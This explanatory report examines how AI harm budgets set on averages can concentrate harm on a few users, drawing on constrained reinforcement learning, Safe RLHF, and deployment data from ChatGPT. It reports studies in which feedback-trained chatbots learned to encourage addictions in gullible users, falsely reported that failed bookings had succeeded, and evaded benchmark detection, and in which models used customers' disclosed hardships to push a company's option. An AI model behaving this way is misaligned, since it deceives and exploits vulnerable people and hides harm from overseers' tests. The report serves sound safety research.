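# Whose Expected Harm Counts When AI Safety Is Budgeted on Average

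## What it means to budget harm on average

A harm budget is the largest amount of expected harm that a developer or regulator allows an AI system to cause. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's severity multiplied by its probability. Many methods for making AI systems safe rely on such a budget. The developer picks a threshold, estimates how much harm the system causes on average across its users and the situations it encounters, and adjusts the system until the average is below the threshold.

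An average measures how much harm occurs without showing who is harmed. Suppose one chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of every ten thousand, at random. Another gives it every time it talks to patients with a certain rare disease, who account for one conversation in ten thousand. Both have the same average, so a budget set on the average would allow both or neither. Whether they are equally acceptable is disputed in moral philosophy and in the regulation of dangerous technologies, and the dispute predates AI.

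### The constrained Markov decision process

The mathematics of such budgets comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. At each step, the system is in some state and takes an action. It then receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state, which depends partly on the action and partly on chance. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. For a language model, the state is the prompt or the conversation so far, the action is a response, and the policy is the model's probability distribution over responses. Mathematicians call this setup a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

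A constrained Markov decision process adds a second score, the cost, and a threshold *d*. If *R* is the total reward over a run and *C* the total cost, the task is to find the policy that solves

maximise E[*R*] subject to E[*C*] ≤ *d*

where E is the average over everything in the process that varies by chance. The second half is an expected-cost constraint. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual test: a policy is feasible if its expected cumulative cost does not exceed the threshold. Among the feasible policies, only reward matters.

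Researchers usually trace the framework to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, although *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) also credits Kallenberg (1983) and Ross (1985). Telecommunications was one of its main applications. Altman's *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* describes networks that carry voice, video and data together, where each kind of traffic needs its own bounds on delay, lost data and throughput. In one type of network, a contract could guarantee these bounds for the length of a session. The guarantee applied to that session alone, so good service to one customer could not make up for bad service to another, as it can when the constraint is on an average over all customers.

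### Safe RLHF and its successors

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the framework to language models. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model is trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Dai and colleagues asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and trained a model on each set of judgments. The reward model scores how helpful a response is. The cost model scores how harmful it is, and should score harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below. Annotators could label a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, including hate speech and child abuse.

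Their first objective maximised expected reward on condition that the cost was at most zero for every prompt and every response the model might generate. They wrote that guaranteeing this for all possible responses "is not straightforward using RL methods", so they replaced this condition with what they called a surrogate, a limit on the expected cost over prompts and responses together. The limit was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the second and third.

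A limit of −3 on the average cost is stricter than a limit of zero, but it still allows serious failures on individual prompts. Harmless responses have negative costs, which offset the positive costs of harmful ones. For example, nine responses at −5 and one at +15 average −3, which meets the limit.

To enforce the limit, Dai and colleagues used a Lagrange multiplier, λ, as the weight on harm. They trained the language model to increase reward minus λ times cost. The multiplier rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. This average is a moving average of the cost model's scores during training, so a single number determines the weight on harm for all prompts.

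The method worked well by its own measure. Human annotators judged 53.08 percent of the starting model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, and 2.45 percent after three rounds. The 2.45 percent is also an average, so it would be the same whether the remaining failures were spread across all kinds of prompts or concentrated in one kind.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) still use this formulation in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. They maximise expected reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, while keeping expected cost at or below a threshold they call a "safety budget". Their method leaves the language model unchanged. In the main version, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and the method picks the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost. A search using a small set of calibration prompts finds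 the right λ.

The derivation also shows that the best policy uses its whole budget whenever the limit has any effect. It reduces the problem to minimising a function of λ alone, whose slope equals the budget minus the expected cost. At a minimum with λ above zero, the slope is zero, so the expected cost equals the budget exactly. Tests on two small models fitted the theory. A lower λ broke the limit, and a higher one reduced helpfulness more than the limit required.

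### Four averages in one number

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, write each expected cost in a form that makes the averaging easy to see. Let *w*(*s*, *a*) be the share of the time, with later steps possibly counting for less, that a system following its policy is in state *s* and takes action *a*. Then

expected cost = sum over all *s* and *a* of *w*(*s*, *a*) × *c*(*s*, *a*)

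up to a constant factor. Two policies with the same sum pass or fail together, however different the terms. The weights combine four kinds of averaging, which are worth separating because a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

A language model samples its responses, so the same person asking the same question may get a safe answer one day and a harmful one the next. An expected cost averages over these draws. The alternative is to limit the cost on every sample path, meaning every course that events could actually take. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) compares the two and finds that, with a limit on expected frequencies, the only optimal policy may violate Bellman's principle of optimality, which says that the rest of an optimal plan must itself be optimal from whatever state has been reached. This happens because low costs in one possible course of events can offset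 high costs in another, so the best action now may depend on what would have happened had chance gone the other way. Limits on each sample path avoid this problem.

*On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* describes two ways to measure long-run cost. The first is the average cost per step as the number of steps goes to infinity, so any finite burst of harm adds nothing to the average. The second multiplies the cost at step *t* by γ to the power *t*, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and adds up the results. If γ is 0.99, a harm at step 100 counts for about 37 percent of the same harm at the start, and a harm at step 500 counts for less than 1 percent. Safe RLHF avoids this choice because it counts the cost once, at the end of each response. It also covers only single-turn conversations, so its budget leaves out harm that builds up over many exchanges.

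The expected cost also depends on the state in which the system starts. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Tercan and Ozay, 2025) shows that it is an average of the expected costs from each starting state, weighted by the probability of starting there. A blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), gives a small example in which the starting state matters a great deal. There are two states, left and right. The system can stay in either state, but it can move only from left to right. The main reward favours moving. A second score, which must average at least zero, is −1 for moving, 0 for staying on the left and +1 for staying on the right. Only the first step counts.

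How the system treats someone who starts on the left depends on how many others start on the right. If 60 percent of runs start on the left, the best policy moves right with probability two thirds. Runs from the left then average −2/3 on the second score, below the required zero, while runs from the right score +1. The overall average is 0.6 × (−2/3) + 0.4 × 1 = 0, so the policy passes. If only half the runs start on the left, the best policy always moves right, and every run from the left scores −1.

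For a language model, the starting states are prompts, and the developer partly chooses their mix. Dai and colleagues changed the mix at the start of each training round by adding prompts their testers had written to provoke harmful answers. Chittepu and colleagues warn that their λ may be sensitive to a mismatch between the calibration prompts and those in actual use. Tercan and Ozay note that a constrained problem generally has no single policy that is best for every starting distribution. Solving a separate problem for each starting state would help but is intractable when there are many states.

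The formula has no term for individual people. It combines outcomes from all users into one distribution without recording whose outcome each one was. This report calls these pooled outcomes. If the weights come from prompts, someone who sends a thousand prompts counts a thousand times as much as someone who sends one. The person harmed may not be a user, as when a model helps to write a threatening letter. The average over contexts can't replace an average over people, since one person passes through many contexts and many people share each context.

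### Individual risk, ex ante and ex post

A person's individual risk is their expected harm from the system, given what can be known about them. The total expected harm is the sum of everyone's individual risks. If all harms are equally severe and each counts as 1, an individual risk is a probability, and the total is the expected number of people harmed.

The words "given what can be known" matter because estimates of a person's risk depend on the information used. If a user with a severe nut allergy asks a chatbot for recipes, anyone who knows about the allergy will put this user's risk above the average, but an analyst who has only the number of users and the number of accidents will give everyone the same figure. The total is the same either way, but risk can look evenly spread just because nobody has examined how users differ.

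We can also judge how harm is shared either ex ante, by the risks people face before the outcome is known, or ex post, by the harms they suffer. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* makes this distinction for decisions that may lead to deaths, separating the fairness of the process that leads to them from the fairness of the deaths themselves.

*Equity Axioms for Public Risks* uses a society of two people to study how a fixed number of expected deaths can be spread over four possible outcomes: neither dies, only the first dies, only the second dies, or both die. If the expected number is one, the first person could die for certain, a coin toss could decide which of the two dies, a coin toss could decide whether both die or neither does, or each could face a separate coin toss. In the last three cases, each person has a one-half chance of dying, but the possible number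 of deaths differs. Exactly one person dies if the coin picks the victim, zero or two die if they share a fate, and zero, one or two die if each has a separate toss.

Analysts of public hazards studied such comparisons long before language models existed. Keeney (1980) pointed out in *Equity and Public Risk* that two common indicators, the average risk per person and the expected number of deaths, do not promote an equitable balance of individual risks. A follow-up in the same journal, *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, asked whether the certain death of one as yet unidentified person among *N* people is equivalent to an independent 1/*N* risk of death for each of them. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but with independent risks and a large population, there is a 37 percent chance that nobody dies and a 26 percent chance that two or more people do.

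### One budget, four policies

The same comparison applies to an AI system with one million users and a budget of 100 expected harms a year. All harms are equally severe, and each affects one user. Four policies each produce exactly 100 expected harms a year.

| Policy | Individual risk in a year | People harmed in a year | Victims known beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10,000 for everyone, independently | Usually between 80 and 120 | No |
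| B | 1 in 100 for 10,000 users, none for the rest | Usually between 80 and 120 | At most the exposed group |
| C | 1 in 10,000 for everyone, all from one possible event | None in 999 years out of 1,000, otherwise 100,000 | No |
| D | Certain harm for 100 people, none for the rest | Exactly 100 | Yes |

Under policy C, a user is harmed only if the event happens (a 1 in 1,000 chance) and the user is then among the 100,000 chosen at random (a 1 in 10 chance). Each user's overall risk is therefore 1 in 10,000, the same as under policy A. Before the outcome is known, no user has a reason to prefer A to C based on personal risk alone. But the annual totals vary much more under C. Their standard deviation, a measure of how far they typically are from the average, is about 3,160 under C and 10 under A.

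Policies A and B differ in the risk to individuals. If the risks in B are independent within the exposed group, the yearly number of victims has a standard deviation of 9.95, almost exactly the same as under A, so a developer who kept only yearly totals could not tell the two policies apart. But each member of the exposed group faces a hundred times the risk that a user faces under A. If the group stays the same for ten years, each member has nearly a 1 in 10 chance of being harmed at least once, compared with 1 in 1,000 for any user under A.

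Policy D removes chance altogether. Its 100 victims are identified, meaning they are known in advance, whereas A's are statistical, meaning about 100 people will be harmed but nobody can tell beforehand which ones. That difference depends on information. If a lottery chose the 100 people in D, each user's risk would be 1 in 10,000 until the result was known. Similarly, if nobody could tell which users belonged to the exposed group in B, an analyst would have to assign the average risk to all million users.

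Past harm is a poor guide to which policy is in force, especially under C. A system running policy C has a 99 percent chance of harming no one in ten years, and if it does harm no one, its record over that time would look far better than that of A, B or D.

In a constrained Markov decision process where the cost is the number of people harmed and *d* is 100, all four policies are feasible, so the optimisation chooses the one with the highest reward. If sparing the 10,000 users in B would make answers slightly less helpful for everyone else, and B therefore had a slightly higher reward than A, the optimisation would choose B over A.

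## How an average limit comes to concentrate harm

A limit on average harm allows harm to be concentrated, but something in the training still has to concentrate it, which can happen in three ways. Safe answers can offset unsafe ones in the average. Optimisation can shift harm to wherever it brings the most reward. A model trained on user feedback can also learn to recognise the users it can exploit.

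### Safe answers that pay for unsafe ones

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "safety compensation" for the way harmless answers offset harmful ones in Safe RLHF. In its example, a model's answers to two prompts have harm scores of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the answer scoring +5 is unsafe. If the safe answer scored −20, the other could score up to +20 and the average would still meet the limit.

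Peng and colleagues call a model "expected safe" if its average cost is at most zero, and "critically safe" if every one of its answers costs at most zero. Critical safety is the stricter standard, because an expected safe model may still give many unsafe answers. Training with an average limit does little about those answers, because once the average is below the limit, the multiplier λ falls and the optimisation shifts towards helpfulness.

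To test this, they trained the model Alpaca-7B on three sets of prompts. On one set, its average harm score was below the limit from the start, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. At the end of training with Safe RLHF, about a third of the answers in each batch of 128 were still unsafe. With their own method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), only a few were unsafe.

RePO counts only positive costs. It replaces each cost *C* with max(*C*, 0), so in the example −10 becomes 0 and +5 stays at 5. The average is then 2.5, and the safe answer no longer makes up for the unsafe one. An average of numbers that are never negative can be zero only if all of them are zero, so requiring

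E[max(*C*, 0)] = 0

amounts to requiring that every answer cost at most zero. That was the condition Dai and colleagues started from and then relaxed. Many others have relaxed it too, according to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025).

In practice, RePO sorts each batch into safe and unsafe answers. For the safe ones, it trains only for higher reward. For the unsafe ones, it weighs reward against cost, using a weight λ that grows as long as any answers are unsafe, up to a fixed maximum. Unlike the multiplier in Safe RLHF, λ never falls.

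Peng and colleagues compared the methods on two models, with a cost limit of zero:

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe answers | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | Before safety training | 7.51 | 41.59% | – |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | +0.16 |
| Alpaca-7B | Before safety training | 6.24 | 43.99% | – |
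| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | +1.01 |

With Safe RLHF, the Llama model's average cost was −6.92, well inside the limit, but 23 percent of its answers had positive costs, meaning they were unsafe. The safe answers must therefore have averaged below −9. In theory, the best policy uses the whole budget, but here the average ended far below zero. One likely reason is that Peng and colleagues did not let λ fall below 1, so harm always carried some weight.

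The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of offsetting. RePO also reached a lower average cost, so some of its advantage may come from stronger pressure against harm in general. The two Llama runs also used different learning rates, and the same cost model guided the training and graded the results. When GPT-4o graded the Llama models, on mostly different prompts, it judged 45.91 percent of answers safe with Safe RLHF and 68.60 percent with RePO. RePO was still clearly ahead, but both figures were much lower than under the cost model.

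*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) documents flaws in the cost model itself. The model learns partly from comparisons of which response is more harmful, so even when both responses are harmless, one must get the higher cost. Five responses to a prompt give ten such comparisons but only five labels of "safe" or "unsafe", and a worked example in the paper shows the comparisons pushing a safe response's cost above zero. The cost model also reacts to words more than to meaning. It rated as unsafe a refusal that warned against social engineering, apparently because the refusal contained words like "dangerous" and "unethical". A harmful answer that avoids such words can pass as safe. This second kind of error does extra damage under an average limit, because a harmful answer with a negative cost also offsets the cost of another harmful answer.

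Pandit and colleagues train a different cost model, which gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. They also use a rectified penalty, but they apply it to the average:

RePO: average of max(*C*, 0)

Pandit and colleagues: max(average of *C* − *d*, 0)

The second penalty is zero whenever the average harm score is within the limit *d*, however bad the worst answers are. The researchers chose this deliberately, arguing that a limit on every answer would make training brittle. No score is below zero, so an extremely safe answer can't earn extra credit, but harmless answers still lower the average. With a limit of 0.05, five answers in a hundred can score 1 without penalty if the other 95 score 0.

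### Harm goes where it brings the most reward

Which five answers are harmful depends on the reward. Some risky answers are more helpful than safe ones. For example, a detailed answer about drug doses may help most people who ask but endanger a few. If harm brings more reward in one group of users than in another, the optimisation can increase the total reward by allowing more harm in that group.

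Suppose that group *i* makes up a share *p* of users and has a harm rate *h*, and that each unit of harm in the group brings *r* of reward. (Each group has its own *p*, *h* and *r*.) The task is to

maximise the sum of *p* × *r* × *h* over all groups, subject to the sum of *p* × *h* being at most *d*

With a multiplier λ on harm, this becomes maximising

the sum of *p* × *h* × (*r* − λ) over all groups, plus λ*d*

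Each group's term is linear in *h*. If *r* is greater than λ, more harm in that group always raises the objective, so *h* goes to its maximum. If *r* is less than λ, *h* goes to zero. The solution therefore allows the maximum harm in the group with the highest reward per unit of harm, then in the next highest, until the budget runs out. A group's size affects how much of the budget it uses but not its place in the order.

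Suppose one group has 90 percent of users and another has 10 percent. A unit of harm brings 1 unit of reward in the large group and 2 in the small one. The budget for average harm is 0.05, and the harm rate in either group can't exceed 0.5.

| How the budget is used | Harm rate, large group | Harm rate, small group | Total expected harm per user | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the small group | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
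| Same rate for everyone | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.055 |
| All in the large group | 0.056 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The best solution harms half of the small group and nobody in the large one. Compared with an even split, it brings 82 percent more reward and exposes each member of the small group to ten times the risk.

Even a small difference in reward is enough to concentrate the harm. If a unit of harm brought 1.01 units of reward in the small group instead of 2, the solution would be the same, although the gain over an even split would be less than 1 percent. So a developer might give up very little reward by spreading the risk.

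This extreme result depends on reward rising in a straight line with harm. If each extra unit of harm brings less reward than the one before, the optimisation stops adding harm to a group once the next unit would bring more reward elsewhere. Suppose the reward per person is the square root of the harm rate in the large group and twice the square root in the small one. The best harm rates are then about 0.038 and 0.154. The small group has four times the large group's risk and bears 31 percent of the harm, compared with 100 percent in the straight-line case.

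The usual penalty for drifting from the original model also softens the result. If this penalty has weight β, the best policy multiplies the original model's probability of each response by

exp((reward − λ × cost) / β)

and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Any response that was possible before training remains possible, and harm rates change gradually as reward changes. But if β is small, the change can be steep. With β at 0.05, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by e to the power 20, which is nearly 500 million.

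The optimisation also needs information that distinguishes the groups. If people in both groups write the same prompts and the model has no other information about them, it must treat them alike. With more information about its users, it can direct harm more precisely at particular groups.

The evidence for this mechanism is mostly mathematical. The tests by Chittepu and colleagues, which they repeated on Llama-3.1-8B, measured average helpfulness and average harm across all prompts, so they can't show which prompts the harm came from.

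The calculation also leaves out who receives the reward. The reward could go to the small group, as when people with chronic pain get franker answers about strong medicines and also bear the risk that comes with them. It could go to all the other users, if protecting the small group would make the system more cautious with everyone. Or it could go to the company, if the reward measures ratings, sales or time spent with the product. The optimal harm rates are the same in all three cases. But people in the small group might accept a risk that brings them better answers, and they have much less reason to accept one that only benefits somebody else.

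### A few harmful episodes

Even if all users are alike, the best policy under an average limit may put all the harm into a few episodes. Suppose a system can follow a safe policy, with no reward and no harm, or a risky one, with 1 unit of each per episode, and average harm is limited to 0.01 units. The system earns the most reward within that limit by following the risky policy in a random 1 percent of episodes. The average harm is then exactly 0.01, but each risky episode causes a hundred times that much.

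This happens in constrained problems generally. A textbook chapter, *Reinforcement Learning* (2015), explains that with *L* limits, the optimal policy may choose its action at random in up to *L* states. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) proves that, under certain conditions, some optimal policy for a problem with *N* limits is a mixture of *N* + 1 fixed policies. With a single limit on harm, the mixture therefore needs at most two policies. If the mixture meets the limit exactly, either both policies meet it exactly or one exceeds it and the other stays far enough below it to compensate.

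The effect on users depends on how often the system makes the random choice. If it chooses separately for each conversation, everyone faces the same small risk. If the developer chooses once for the whole deployment, the expected harm is the same, but there is a 99 percent chance that nobody comes to harm and a 1 percent chance that everybody gets the risky policy.

Random behaviour can be undesirable in itself. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Developers could require a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. Finding the best one is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known, but the paper gives an efficient way to approximate it.

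But a deterministic policy can concentrate harm too. Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2018), in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, prove that an optimal deterministic policy exists if the relevant probability distributions are "atomless", meaning that no single state has a probability above zero. Roughly speaking, there are then so many slightly different situations that the differences between them can replace random choice. The policy can take the risky action every time in 1 percent of situations, instead of 1 percent of the time in every situation. The average is the same, but the risk now falls on whoever is in those situations, so removing the randomness could make individual risks less equal.

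A stricter limit avoids the problem. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) requires the limit to hold from every point the system can reach, not just on average from the start. In the proof, the limit applies again after each random choice, so one option can't make up for another that breaks it. Every option must therefore be acceptable by itself, and the system can simply take the best one.

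### Training that finds vulnerable users

So far, the groups and their rewards have been fixed in advance. But a system that learns from people's reactions can learn which people it can harm to increase its reward, or even make people easier to exploit. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) describes an algorithm trained to recommend political content to simulated users. Its early recommendations polarised them, and it then had more success recommending content that matched their new views. Recommender systems usually measure reward by clicks, likes and similar signals, which can rise even as users become worse off.

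Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied the same problem in chatbots in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and trained it on feedback from simulated users. Another language model played the users and rated each answer from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers used the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as positive examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as negative ones, to approximate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

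In one of four settings, users asked a chatbot therapist about problems such as gambling, smoking or violent impulses. In another, the chatbot tried to book a flight or a restaurant table, but its booking tool failed. In the other two, users asked for advice on risky choices or raised political questions. At first, all users were "gameable", meaning the chatbot could get good ratings from them by harmful means. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging addictions, telling users that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreeing with extreme political views.

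Real users probably wouldn't all reward a therapist for encouraging an addiction, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Background notes described the gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful answers while behaving normally with everyone else. It could respond differently to two nearly identical messages if the users' background notes differed.

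The model could identify gullible users without being given a description of them. In a follow-up experiment where half the users were gameable, the only clue was a favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to exploit the difference even faster. In another experiment, all users opened with the same kind of message, so the model could tell them apart only by their replies. It made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent with the others.

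A short calculation shows why clues matter so much. Let *q* be the probability that a user is gameable. Suppose that a harmful answer gains *a* points of reward with a gameable user and loses *b* points with anyone else. It pays on average if

*q* × *a* > (1 − *q*) × *b*

If *q* is 2 percent and the model has no clues, *a* must be more than 49 times *b* for a harmful answer to gain reward. If a clue raises *q* to 90 percent for a particular user, *a* need only be more than one ninth of *b*. A harmful answer that would lose reward if the model gave it to everyone can therefore gain reward if the model gives it only to users for whom *q* is high.

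Standard tests missed the problem. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Scores often barely differed from the original model's, even when all the training users had been gameable. When only 2 percent had been gameable, the scores were the same. The benchmarks did not contain the clues that set off the harmful behaviour.

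Attempts to prevent this harm had mixed results. Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety examples to each round, up to 75 percent of the training data. This did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting but improved benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped more, but in the booking setting the model switched from lying about failed bookings to talking users out of booking. One reply asked whether the user really wanted to travel to New York in such bad weather.

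These users were simulated, and some of the settings were artificial. For example, the booking tool always failed. In the settings where all users were gameable, Williams and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one model. They did not test the method on real people, which would have raised ethical problems.

The study also set no limit on expected harm. Apart from the attempts at prevention, the training aimed only to increase user ratings. The study shows that training can find a gameable 2 percent of users, but not that it would still exploit them under a harm budget. An average limit might not prevent this. If the model harmed every gameable user and nobody else, the average harm rate would be 2 percent, which a budget of 5 percent would allow. A budget of 1 percent would force the model to do less harm, but gameable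 users would still bear all of it, because harming anyone else would bring no reward.

### Evidence from newer models and real users

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested parts of this process in 15 newer models acting as customer-service assistants. They asked each model which of two options it would recommend, then secretly instructed it to promote the other. In one case, an airline customer short of money had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times without the instruction, but when instructed to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's money troubles as a reason to take it.

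Each message from a vulnerable customer had a matching one that said the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." Jiang and colleagues counted an assistant as exploiting a customer if it used what the customer had said about their situation to push the company's option. They then measured how much more the hidden goal increased exploitation for the vulnerable version than for the matching one. Across nine open-source models combined, the difference was 6.7 percentage points for anxious customers and 10.4 for those short of money. These differences rose to 11.6 and 15.8 points when the instruction promised the model 100 points for success and told it to think about what the customer feared.

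Not every vulnerability had this effect. The open-source models were less likely to exploit customers who said they knew little about the subject than those who claimed to know a lot, and having nobody to ask for advice made no difference. Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the company's option, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to do it, but GPT-6.1-sol promoted it in at most 2.1 percent of replies. When GPT-5.4-mini had an openly stated goal, it was less likely to exploit people who were short of money than people who were not. These results suggest developers can prevent much of this behaviour.

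Jiang and colleagues gave the models the goal as an instruction, whereas the models in the experiment by Williams and colleagues learned it from feedback. Jiang and colleagues also studied only what the assistants wrote, not what customers then did. Still, their study shows that many current models can already use a personal disclosure against the person who made it, so training would not have to teach them this from scratch. It also shows that the reward can go to the airline, which saves money at the customer's expense if the customer takes the voucher.

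*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined a sample of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from December 2025, looking for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgments, or lead the user to hand over important personal decisions. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, found in 0.076 percent of conversations. Less severe cases were more common. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. The rate was also higher among users who seemed more vulnerable.

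Sharma and colleagues then looked at a separate set of conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the problems got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice and showed signs of regret. Users can mark a conversation down for harm only if they notice the harm, so training on these ratings could reward harms they don't recognise.

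Developers don't have to train on raw ratings, though. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts to invite the problems they were studying, had Claude write up to 32 answers to each, and selected the answers that the preference model scored highest. This had little effect on how many of the selected answers were problematic, so the preference model neither reproduced the users' apparent preference for such answers nor corrected for it.

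The simulated users in these experiments are also simpler than real people, because Williams and colleagues made each one either gameable or not. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) finds that people's susceptibility depends on the context and on how the model words its answer. Appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects, some of which remained a week later. The same person might therefore be easy to exploit after a bereavement and hard to exploit a year later. Harm would then fall on people at particular times in their lives, and a developer who looked only for a fixed group of vulnerable users could miss it.

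## What deployed systems show

Published figures for a few deployed systems are detailed enough to compare an overall rate with the rates for particular people or situations. These systems include ChatGPT, the face search that British police use, and Waymo's driverless taxis. In tests of the police software, more than half of the false matches came from searches for Black women, who were 15 percent of the volunteers. By contrast, Waymo's cars have reduced injury crashes with pedestrians even more than injury crashes overall.

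### ChatGPT users in distress

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. About 0.05 percent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent. For possible psychosis or mania, the figures are 0.07 percent of users and 0.01 percent of messages. For unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT, they are 0.15 percent and 0.03 percent. Some people fall into more than one category.

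Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put weekly users at 800 million. At that scale, these percentages would mean that 1.2 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 560,000 show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

The rate for users is higher than the rate for messages because a single message is enough for a user to count, while everything else that user writes lowers the message rate. The two are related as follows:

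message rate = user rate × share of affected users' messages that show signs × (messages per affected user ÷ messages per average user)

If people with signs of psychosis or mania write as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows such signs, or one in fourteen if they write twice as many. The same calculation doesn't work for the suicide figures, because OpenAI used a narrower definition for users than for messages.

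The user rate is closer to individual risk, but it covers only one week. If the same people show signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly rate is also 0.07 percent of users. If they are different people each week, it could be as high as 3.6 percent. The weekly figures fit both cases, but the harm would be far more concentrated in the first.

The message rate shows how little a serious failure can add to an average. Suppose that a chatbot responds badly to 1 in 50 messages with suicidal signs. These are 0.05 percent of all messages, so the failures add

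0.0005 × 0.02 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000, to the overall failure rate. If the chatbot already fails on 100 of every 100,000 messages, it now fails on 101. Even if it failed on every message with suicidal signs, the total would rise only to 150. But someone who writes 20 such messages has about a one in three chance of at least one bad response, if the failures are independent. A test made up mostly of ordinary messages could easily miss this, just as standard benchmarks missed the exploitation of 2 percent of users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

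OpenAI did not rely on an overall average. It worked with more than 170 clinicians, wrote guidelines for each kind of sensitive conversation, and measured how often an updated version of its GPT-5 model broke them:

| Kind of conversation | Fall in poor responses in actual use | Fall in poor responses compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Good responses in automated tests, before and after |
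|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

These are large improvements, but they occur in rare conversations, so they would barely change an average. OpenAI reported the falls in actual use only as relative changes, without the underlying rates. A fall of 65 percent could mean that poor responses to suicidal users went from 20 percent to 7 percent, or from 2 percent to 0.7 percent. Without the starting rate, nobody outside the company can calculate the total expected harm.

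The automated tests can't provide the missing rate, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to make the model fail. It warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic", so it would be a mistake to multiply the 9 percent failure rate in the suicide tests by the share of messages with suicidal signs. The experts agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so some of the remaining failures are disagreements about what a good response would be.

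Long conversations are a particular concern because a model's safeguards may weaken as a conversation goes on. On a new set of difficult long conversations, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95 percent reliable, but it did not specify whether this rate was per response or per conversation. At 95 percent per response, a conversation with 20 responses would have a 64 percent chance of at least one failure, again assuming independence.

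OpenAI broke down its results by conversation topic, but not by users' age, language or country, so an improvement could have reached some groups more than others. The company also chose what to publish. Raicu quotes Steven Adler, who used to lead safety research projects at OpenAI, warning that AI companies are more inclined to release material that reflects well on them. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review.

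### Did the chatbot cause the harm?

None of OpenAI's prevalence figures measures harm caused by ChatGPT. With hundreds of millions of users, some will be suicidal or psychotic whatever the chatbot does. The journalist Kashmir Hill, also quoted by Raicu, wrote that ChatGPT had caused some vulnerable users to break with reality. Counting conversations can't settle this causal claim. A chatbot that agrees with a delusion may make it worse, but a person who is becoming ill may also start spending more time with a chatbot.

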